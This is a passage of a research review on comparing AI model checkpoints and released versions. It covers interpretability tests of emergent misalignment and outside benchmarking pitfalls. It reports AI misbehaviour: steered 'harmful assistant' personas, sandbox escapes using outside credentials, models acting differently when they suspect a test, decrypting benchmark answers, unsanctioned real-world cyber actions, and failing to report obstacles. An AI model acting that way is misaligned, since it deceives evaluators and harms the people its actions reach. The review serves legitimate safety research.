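Restoring the old activations can show where in the model the change lies, but not which of the two explanations is correct, because undoing any change removes its effects. The other two tests can mislead because training could build a new preference out of old concepts, much as a person who has long understood revenge may come to want it. The direction would then already exist in the earlier checkpoint, and strengthening it might well produce the behaviour, even though that checkpoint did not have the preference.

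### Old features in new contexts

The idea that fine-tuning leaves most of a model intact is older than these methods. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Affect Your Model?*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied models trained on artificial tasks and found that fine-tuning rarely altered the underlying capabilities. It typically added a minimal transformation on top, which they called a wrapper. When they trained the model further on a task that needed a wrapped capability, the model began using it again within a few steps. Liu and colleagues' once-Republican models similarly turned back unusually easily, although those experiments concerned opinions rather than skills.

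In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) looked for the same pattern in chat models using sparse autoencoders. These small networks learn a dictionary of directions, called features, and rebuild each list of activations by adding up a few of them. Many features respond to something recognisable, such as Python code. The researchers trained dictionaries of 65,536 features on six base models, with 100 features active at a time, and then used them to rebuild the activations of the corresponding chat models. The share of variation that the dictionaries missed rose by only 7 to 8 percentage points. About 5 of those points came from switching the text from web pages to conversations, and 2 or 3 from switching the model.

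Galichin and colleagues also examined tokens for which the two models' activations had clearly diverged. Of the features active in either model on these tokens, only 10% to 50% were active in both. They conclude that fine-tuning mainly changes when existing features become active.

Their test case was refusal in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. They picked the 64 dictionary features that responded most strongly to harmful requests in the chat model, and picked 64 for the base model in the same way. Only 5 features were on both lists. They then combined the features on each list to approximate the direction that controls refusal as closely as possible. Removing the chat list's approximation from the chat model's activations cut the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, while removing the base list's approximation left it at about 70%. Adding the chat list's approximation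 made the chat model refuse harmless requests about half the time, compared with under 5% for the base list's.

This is good evidence that features found in a base model can carry refusal in its successor, but weaker evidence that nothing new was needed. The approximation had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the true refusal direction, so it accounted for about a quarter (0.51²) of that direction's squared length. The remainder may include something that the base model's dictionary lacks. The researchers intervened only on the chat model, so the results don't show that strengthening the same features in the base model would make it refuse. The formats also differed, since the researchers took the chat model's activations at the end of its chat template and the base model's at a line break.

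### Features for malicious characters

The most direct attempts to strengthen an old feature concern emergent misalignment, in which bad behaviour spreads from narrow training data to unrelated subjects. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2026) used sparse features to compare models before and after such training, and traced the misbehaviour to features for unpleasant characters. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the analysis on four open models with a matched control. For each model, they trained one copy on subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or computer security, and another on benign answers in the same field. The harmful copies gave misaligned answers 16.7% to 35.0% of the time, compared with at most 0.4% for the benign copies.

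They gave both copies the same 44 prompts and ranked every feature by the difference in its average activation. Most of the 200 features that rose the most were unrelated to alignment, but some responded to sarcasm, manipulation or attempts to make a model drop its restrictions. Features for refusal and the assistant's identity weakened.

Vetter and colleagues then chose about 30 promising features per model and strengthened them one at a time in well-behaved models. A fifth of them caused misalignment. The strongest, in Gemma 3 27B, produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with 35% after harmful training of the same model. As a check, they steered three of the models with 50 random features from the same top-200 lists. At the best setting for each feature, the random features produced misaligned answers 0.06% to 0.20% of the time on average, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the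 promising ones.

So the features existed before the harmful training, and strengthening one could produce the behaviour. It is less clear that the harmful training worked through the same features, since a feature that can produce a behaviour isn't necessarily how training produced it. How much a feature rose did not predict its effect when steered. In Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, weakening the feature that best caused misalignment failed to cure the misaligned copies across all three fields, although weakening a different Gemma 2 feature brought the misalignment rate close to 1%.

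Activations can also partly predict where misalignment will appear. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded models' activations on test questions before narrow fine-tuning and used them to predict how well aligned the answers would be afterwards. The predictions explained 20% to 50% of the variation between questions, whether the activations came from the pretrained base model or from the assistant built on it.

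This may mostly reflect the questions rather than a preference already present in the earlier model. Some questions get harmful answers from almost any model trained on bad advice, and their subject can be detected in the activations. A more direct test compares the base model's own answers with those of the misaligned model. On the larger question sets, the two models' harmlessness scores had an average correlation of about 0.30, which means one model's scores account for about 9% of the variation in the other's. Zhang and colleagues also point out that if the earlier model alone determined the outcome, different harmful datasets would produce nearly identical scores on each question, but they don't.

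### Moving activations between checkpoints

In activation patching, an experimenter runs two models on the same text and copies some of the activations from one into the other. In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) copied the stored record of earlier tokens that a model uses to generate each new one. They copied it in both directions between assistants and their fine-tuned versions, for twelve trained behaviours and three models.

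After training on bad medical advice, Qwen2.5-7B gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time. The original model never did so on its own, but it gave misaligned answers 4.8% of the time when it used the fine-tuned copy's record of the whole conversation. Giving the fine-tuned copy the original's record mostly removed the behaviour. Habits such as always answering in German also transferred through the record, while skills such as converting Georgian spelling to pronunciation mostly did not.

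The original weights can therefore write misaligned answers when given an altered reading of the conversation. But the trained weights produced that reading, so it could have contained a preference that training created. The pattern also depends on the training method. The fine-tuned models relied less on their own record when the learning rate was higher or when training changed all the weights instead of a small adapter.

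Patching can narrow the change down to a few components. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on three kinds of bad advice. They then restored the original output of five of the model's 576 attention heads, which move information between tokens.

| Training data | Misaligned answers | After restoring five selected heads | After restoring five random heads |
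|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The selected heads clearly matter, although the test used only nine prompts, and more than half of the misalignment from medical advice remained after the replacement. The same replacement barely changed the relative preference for misaligned answers in a copy trained on benign medical advice. Haseeb and Tahir have located a good part of the change, but as with any restoration, the result is consistent with training having either released an existing preference or created a new one.

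In *TuCo*, Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025) adjust the size of the change instead of removing it. At every layer, they compute what the pretrained layer would have produced from the same input and attribute the rest of the output to fine-tuning. Increasing that contribution by 25% in Llama 2 13B raised the model's agreement with Christian beliefs by 24%. The division is exact, but like the subtractions between refusal counts, it leaves a remainder that combines anything fine-tuning added with anything the model no longer suppresses.

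### Reused skills and new ones

A direction for a behavior can exist in a base model but produce that behavior only after fine-tuning. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) computed a direction for backtracking, where a model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another. Adding the base model's version to the fine-tuned reasoning model made it backtrack, but neither model's version had that effect in the base model.

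Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, carried out a more ambitious test, trying to rebuild a reasoning model from its base. They found between 5 and 15 types of reasoning step for each model, such as checking a result, and trained a steering direction that produces each type in the base model. The base model then solved mathematics problems while the reasoning model read along. Wherever the two disagreed about the next token, the reasoning model's activations determined which direction to add. The researchers measured success as

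recovery = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base),

where each term is an accuracy.

The results depended on how the reasoning model was trained. Three of the reasoning models were trained from the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B, which solved about 70% of a set of school mathematics problems. For a version trained only by reinforcement learning, the hybrid solved 95.5% and the reasoning model 97.2%, a recovery of 94%. For a version trained to imitate another model's reasoning, the hybrid solved 78.4% and the reasoning model 97.6%, a recovery of 32%. A version trained by imitation and then reinforcement learning had a recovery of 29%. Across all the models and tests, recovery averaged about 76% after reinforcement learning and 11% after imitation.

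Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use steps it already knows, while imitation teaches it new ones. The claim about reinforcement learning is well supported. Replacing the learned directions with random ones left the hybrid worse than the base model, and choosing the type of step at random cut recovery to 20–28%. The claim about imitation rests on a failure to rebuild the model, and they acknowledge that better steering directions might have succeeded.

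If that result is right, it is the best evidence here that ordinary post-training can create something new. There is no theoretical reason why it couldn't. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) shows that small networks can learn a feature during fine-tuning that they did not learn in pretraining, while their old features change little. Neither result is about preferences, though, and a model might learn a new way of reasoning without acquiring new preferences.

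### Features that only seem new

Researchers can use a crosscoder to look for new features. It learns one dictionary of features from the activations of two checkpoints. Each feature has a single strength f, which depends on the text, and two directions, d_base for the base model and d_chat for the chat model. If d_base shrinks to zero length, researchers class the feature as exclusive to the chat model, but training may not have created it.

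Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that the standard training objective can produce this result by itself. To keep the dictionary simple, the objective charges each active feature a penalty of

f × (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖),

where ‖d‖ is the length of d. Take a concept that both models represent equally, with f and both lengths equal to 1. One shared feature costs 1 + 1 = 2. Two separate features, one for each model, also cost 1 + 1 = 2, so the objective gives the crosscoder no reason to prefer the true description. And if the base model represents the concept more weakly, the penalty can push d_base to zero although the concept is still there.

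Minder and colleagues checked for these errors by measuring how much each supposedly exclusive feature helped to rebuild the base model's activations. In Gemma 2 2B, the standard crosscoder had marked 3,176 features as exclusive to the chat model, and most failed the check. The researchers also trained a crosscoder that limits the number of active features instead of penalising their lengths. This discourages splitting one concept into two features, because both count towards the limit. Most of the features that this crosscoder marked as exclusive passed.

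*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that another group measured the two lengths jointly and found no exclusive features. If the joint length is √(‖d_base‖² + ‖d_chat‖²), the penalty is about 1.4 for the shared feature in the example and still 2 for the separate pair, so the objective favours sharing. The number of "new" features therefore depends partly on the researcher's choice of penalty. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) instead reserves part of the dictionary for features of one model only. This helps to find real differences, but finding features in the reserved part is not by itself evidence of a difference.

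Some of the features that survived Minder and colleagues' check respond to harmful requests, some to false statements by the user and some to questions about the model's own emotions. The researchers added features to the base model's activations and passed the result through the chat model's remaining layers. Adding the more chat-specific half reduced the difference from the chat model's own predictions by 50% near the start of an answer, and adding the less specific half reduced it by 6%. But Minder and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell a feature learned in training from an old one that now responds to different text. Also, 40% of the exclusive features respond mainly to the chat template's markers, so some of them may relate more to the format of a conversation than to the model's conduct in it.

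Harmless training also changes measurements of a model's internals. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) isolated what reasoning training had changed in one part of a model's computation, and about 48% of the resulting features resembled ordinary language-model features, responding to punctuation or common words. A developer who compared only the frozen and final checkpoints could easily pick out a few sinister-looking features from a long list of harmless changes.

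The labels can also be misleading. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which people looked for patterns in the sentences that most strongly activated a given direction. They found a pattern for 80% of a model's own coordinates and 82% of random directions. The steering tests matter because a convincing description is no evidence that the model uses the feature.

As with behaviour, a developer can address this by running the whole analysis on the frozen copy and a matched control, then counting the features that seem to exist in only one of them. That count estimates how many such features to expect from harmless training and the method's errors.

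### Why having the feature is not having the preference

A base model learns to continue confessions, sermons, thrillers and medical textbooks, so it needs features for both cruel and kind characters. When Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for text that activated their misalignment features, they found recurring stories of villains and domination. A researcher might put the chance of finding such a feature at 99% in a model that prefers malice and 95% in a model that only knows what villains are like. Finding the feature would then be very weak evidence, because it would multiply the odds that the model prefers malice by only 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04.

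Loos and Eberle's German example makes the same point with a less dramatic behavior. Their models could write German before fine-tuning, and the trained habit moved easily into the original weights. That ease doesn't show that the original models already preferred to write German.

Steering provides stronger evidence, but it can create the preference it is meant to detect. When Vetter and colleagues strengthened the most powerful Gemma 3 feature, the model produced text in the voice of a self-proclaimed "harmful assistant", sometimes with a note that its cruel plans were hypothetical. That looks at least as much like role-play as like a preference the model already had.

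An old feature can also grow stronger as a side effect of training on something else. *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry* (2026) attributes this to overlap between feature directions, which occurs because models store more features than they have dimensions. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.3, adding 10 units along one raises the reading along the other by 3. Training on bad advice could therefore strengthen nearby harmful features even if the model had no earlier preference for them. The study found that features from data that causes misalignment lie closer to harmful features than those from other data do, and that removing the training examples closest to harmful features reduced misalignment by 34.5%.

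The "revealed" explanation requires something in the earlier checkpoint to have held the preference back, so a better test would remove that restraint instead of pushing the model towards the preference. Two studies suggest candidates. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that features for a helpful assistant counteract the misbehaviour, and Vetter and colleagues reduced misalignment by strengthening features that harmful training had weakened. An experimenter could remove these features from the frozen copy and give it neutral prompts. Consistent malice across many prompts would suggest that the assistant features had suppressed an existing disposition, while a mixture of kind, cruel and indifferent characters would suggest that the model had no settled preference.

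Researchers have no known answer against which to check an internal test's result on an ordinary checkpoint, so they should first try the test on models whose history they know. Kaplan's internal readings, which suggested that a harmful tendency persisted while reasoning hid it, are easier to trust because he had trained the tendency into the model himself. If the obstacle test could not distinguish a copy trained to hide a preference from one that never had it, its result on any other checkpoint would be very weak evidence.

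## Comparing released versions from outside

Most people who compare commercial models can use them only through a company's website or API, so they cannot save a checkpoint, train a matched control or read activations. They can ask an older and a newer version the same questions, but the developer chose what to change between the two and usually has not disclosed it.

### Several changes at once

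Comparing released versions from outside is observational, because the researcher does not decide how the versions differ, as they would in an experiment. Between two releases, a developer may change the training data, training methods and model size, and an outsider cannot vary one of these while holding the others fixed. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and methods of Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as undisclosed. Developers publish a report called a system card with each major model, but it may say little about what changed in training. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) found no meaningful difference between the training summary in the latest card and those in earlier cards.

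The product also includes more than the weights, usually a system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions, and safeguards that block some requests. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of one underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards and is open to everyone, while Mythos has looser ones and is available to organisations that apply and are approved. An approved organisation can therefore measure the effect of the safeguards alone by comparing Fable 5.2 with Mythos 5.2. Comparing Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2 is less informative, because both the model and its safeguards changed.

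Safeguards can even change which model answers. When Fable 5.2 blocks a cybersecurity request, Anthropic supplies an answer from the older Opus 4.8 instead, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. In early testing, Fable 5.2 had about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks than Fable 5.1. Suppose that the earlier version blocks 20 of 100 security tasks and the later one blocks 8, that both underlying models solve 70% of the tasks they attempt, and that the substitute solves 40%. The two products then score

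0.80 × 70 + 0.20 × 40 = 64.0

0.92 × 70 + 0.08 × 40 = 67.6.

The score rises by 3.6 points although the underlying model is no better. This is a real improvement for a customer deciding whether to upgrade, who gets the whole package, but it did not come from training.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

The best-known outside comparison is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023). It tested the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 with the same prompts and the default system prompt. The table shows some of the GPT-4 results, in per cent.

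| Test | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Telling prime from composite numbers, when asked to reason step by step | 84.0 | 51.1 |
| The same, without that request | 59.6 | 51.0 |
| Programs that passed their tests as delivered | 52 | 10 |
| Programs that passed after removal of surrounding text | 52 | 70 |
| Opinion questions answered | 97.6 | 22.1 |
| US medical exam questions answered correctly | 86.6 | 82.4 |

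The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) that a change in behaviour is not a loss of ability, after many readers took the first and third rows as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse. The programming results support them. The June version had started to put formatting marks around its code, which made the file invalid. Once Chen and colleagues removed the marks, it did better than its predecessor, though with only 50 problems the improvement could be due to chance.

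The prime-number result is harder to interpret. In June, GPT-4 mostly did not follow the request to reason, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. It called 99.7% of the numbers composite, which gives about 50% accuracy on a test where half the numbers are prime. It may still have been able to work out the answers with a different prompt, but the study did not establish that. Even if it could, the change was a problem for customers whose software depended on the earlier behaviour.

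As a null test, Chen and colleagues also ran each version of GPT-3.5 twice on the opinion questions. The March version gave different answers to 2.8% of the questions on the second run, and the June version to 7.0%. Since 27% of the answers differed between March and June, randomness explains only a small part of the change. The rest could come from training, but a new default system prompt could also have caused it. GPT-4 directly answered 21% of a set of sensitive questions in March and 5% in June. Chen and colleagues suspected a stronger "safety layer", but refusals look much the same from outside whether they come from the weights or a filter.

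### Changes behind an unchanged name

Chen and colleagues could at least choose between dated versions. With some model names, the provider can switch to a new version without telling anyone. Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-5 twice through one such name, two months apart. According to Kaplan's summary of their study, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Anyone who had relied on the first test to judge the service two months later would have been wrong. The reversal does not show whether OpenAI had changed the weights, the instructions or something else.

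Frequent testing can help date an unannounced change. *ChatLog* (2023) followed ChatGPT month by month and found that its score on a reading test fell from 58.1 to 48.2 between March and April 2023. Performance was then stable until a second notable change between June and July. Jumps between stable periods suggest updates, although a change in the testing software could produce the same pattern.

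Even a named release can be ambiguous, because outside evaluators often receive a model before its developer has finished it. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2 on the day of the release, 9 November, but its observations dated from 23 September. Another METR report calls the snapshot METR tested "Model 3 Early". METR judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. That conclusion strictly applies only to the September snapshot, because the public version may differ.

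### What developers compare in system cards

Developers can make better comparisons than outsiders, because they can run older models on the same tests and switch off the safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports tests of the model as an agent without the extra safeguards it has in production. Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate and dual-use security tasks at the highest rate of the models tested, and refused malicious requests at the lowest rate. Both results may reflect a greater readiness to do security work, which is scored as helpfulness in one test and as a fault in the other. In long conversations, Opus 5.5 handled biological weapons better than Opus 5 did, but tracking and surveillance worse, and these differences could have cancelled out in an overall safety score.

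The comparison for Mythos 5.2 showed a larger difference. Anthropic placed models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep a program isolated, and recorded how often they used credentials or files from outside it. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5 in 39%. The first two figures are practically the same, since even with 1,000 scenarios for each model, chance alone could easily produce a difference of 1.5 points. The drop from 39% is far too large to be noise in any reasonably sized test, so behaviour on this test did improve. It is less clear that the models would have differed so much in real use.

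OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports more mixed results. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests it more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. An outsider who tested the older model through the plain interface and the newer one in Codex might therefore have seen no decline in candour, or even an improvement.

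### When a model recognises the test

Both companies reported that the newer model showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested (evaluation awareness). Anthropic said this made Mythos 5.2's real-world behaviour harder to predict. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

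Anthropic's figure is lower because it measures something narrower. Its investigators read the model's internal activity during simulated conversations, and a judge model scored each conversation for awareness from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model's suspicion that it was being tested seemed to shape a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts reached that score, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that the system card gives almost no estimate of how much awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

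Without that estimate, a difference between versions is hard to interpret. Let p be the share of scenarios that a model recognises as tests, u its rate of misbehaviour when it suspects nothing, and a its rate when it suspects a test. The observed rate is

r = (1 − p)u + pa.

Suppose two versions both misbehave 20% of the time when they don't suspect a test and never when they do. If the older one recognises 30% of the scenarios as tests and the newer one 90%, their scores are 14% and 2%. The newer model looks seven times safer, although the two would behave identically with users when they don't suspect a test. Unequal awareness can also hide a decline in behaviour. If both versions score 10%, but the older recognises 20% of the scenarios and the newer 60%, their rates when they don't suspect a test are 10/0.8 = 12.5% and 10/0.4 = 25%. The newer model's rate would be double the older one's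 despite equal scores like those OpenAI reported on most tests.

The formula also gives a rough estimate of how much awareness could have affected the sandbox result. If Mythos 5.2 misbehaved 39% of the time, like Mythos 5, when it suspected nothing, and never otherwise, it would have to recognise 92% of the scenarios as tests to score 3.1%. AISI's figure of 96% makes that conceivable. If awareness affected only 43% of scenarios, as in Anthropic's audit, the rate would have fallen only to about 22%, so awareness would account for just under half of the drop. Both awareness figures come from other tests, so these estimates are not conclusive. Opus 5.5 had a lower awareness score and almost the same sandbox result, which is some evidence that better training also contributed.

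A more direct approach is to vary what the model is told. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two versions of Fable a task with a tempting shortcut. Some runs began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The table shows how often each version took the shortcut.

| | Without the line | With the line | Change |
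|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% | −4 points |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% | −27 points |
| Gap between versions | 23 points | 46 points | |

Adding one sentence doubled the apparent improvement between the versions. peralice calls the work very tentative, since it took a couple of days and the table covers a single environment. Fable 5.2 did cheat on another task, which had a flawed scoring program but was not built as a trap. The design also cannot show what a model would do if it were certain nobody was testing it. Fable 5.2 may already have been suspicious in some of the runs without that sentence, and if so, the true gap between the versions is smaller than 23 points.

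Awareness of being tested does not always make a model behave better. In Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 recognised a test of web research and decrypted the answers, which raises a capability score without any gain in research skill. A model may also behave worse if it thinks nobody real can be hurt. In 2026, AISI gave Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise with internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the exercise in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, without valid grounds, that its targets were simulated.

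Models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better in this exercise. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or greater awareness of being tested. Comparing the released versions on the exercise cannot settle this, because the later models differ from Mythos 5 in both respects.

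There is also evidence that a model's awareness of being tested sometimes matters little. Fable 5.1 hardly changed its behaviour when told about the benchmark. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Kaplan found that responses to the most test-like questions in his study changed at least as much after harmful training as responses to the others. He also cites Knecht and colleagues (2026), who found that reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. An evaluator therefore can't dismiss a result just because the model says it may be in a test. The evaluator has to measure the effect of awareness for each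 version, since it was small in Fable 5.1 and large in its successor.

Hua and colleagues (2025), also cited by Kaplan, trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its activations so that it behaved during the test as it did with real users. This method requires access to the model's internals, so outsiders cannot use it on a commercial model. Kaplan notes that one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

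### Running both versions side by side

An outsider can still rule out many other explanations for a difference between versions. The evaluator should use dated snapshots instead of names the provider can redirect to another model, and should rerun the older version alongside the newer one, preferably alternating between them. Both versions need the same system prompt, tools, time limits and number of attempts. Each also needs a null test.

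The material has to be the same too, which is difficult outside a laboratory. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has used successive Claude models to find security flaws in it. Brian Grinstead of Mozilla told Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the discovery figures of Mythos 5.1. But he said that each round had left fewer and subtler bugs for the next, so the two versions did not search equally difficult code. If the searches were otherwise alike, the doubling may understate the improvement. Running both versions on a saved copy of the older code would give a fairer comparison, as long as the newer model's training data did not include the published fixes.

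Even when the same judge model scores both versions, its accuracy can change during the study. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, the judge looked up references on the web, and it got worse at finding them during data collection. It began to mistake real works for invented ones, and some answers had to be judged again. If an older model's answers had been judged before this decline and a newer model's afterwards, the newer model would have seemed to invent more sources. The evaluator should therefore run the judge on both sets together, in random order.

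Each version should also be tested with reasoning on and off, since Kaplan's harmfully trained models looked sound in one setting and not in the other. Reasoning also affected the GPT-4 results, where the gap between March and June on prime numbers was 33 points with a prompt to reason and 9 points without one. If a provider does not allow reasoning to be switched off, the conclusion should be limited to the setting tested.

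### Keeping retired models

These comparisons are impossible once the older model is unavailable. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models, and of future models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. This does not guarantee that outsiders can run a retired model. OpenAI publishes the dates when customers will lose access to older models through its API.

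Access to a model can also be restricted before it is retired. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that restrictions on Fable 5 had been lifted, and that OpenAI had limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the White House's request. Evaluators who plan to use a current model as a later control should test it while it is available and save its complete answers, along with the prompts and settings.

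Saved answers can partly substitute for a retired model. A new judge can score them together with a later version's answers, which removes differences between judges. But saved answers cannot show how the old model would have answered a question written after its retirement, or whether a line about a benchmark in the prompt would have changed its behaviour. To find out, the developer has to run the old weights again with the original system prompt, safeguards and software, because the weights alone would not reproduce the product that people used.
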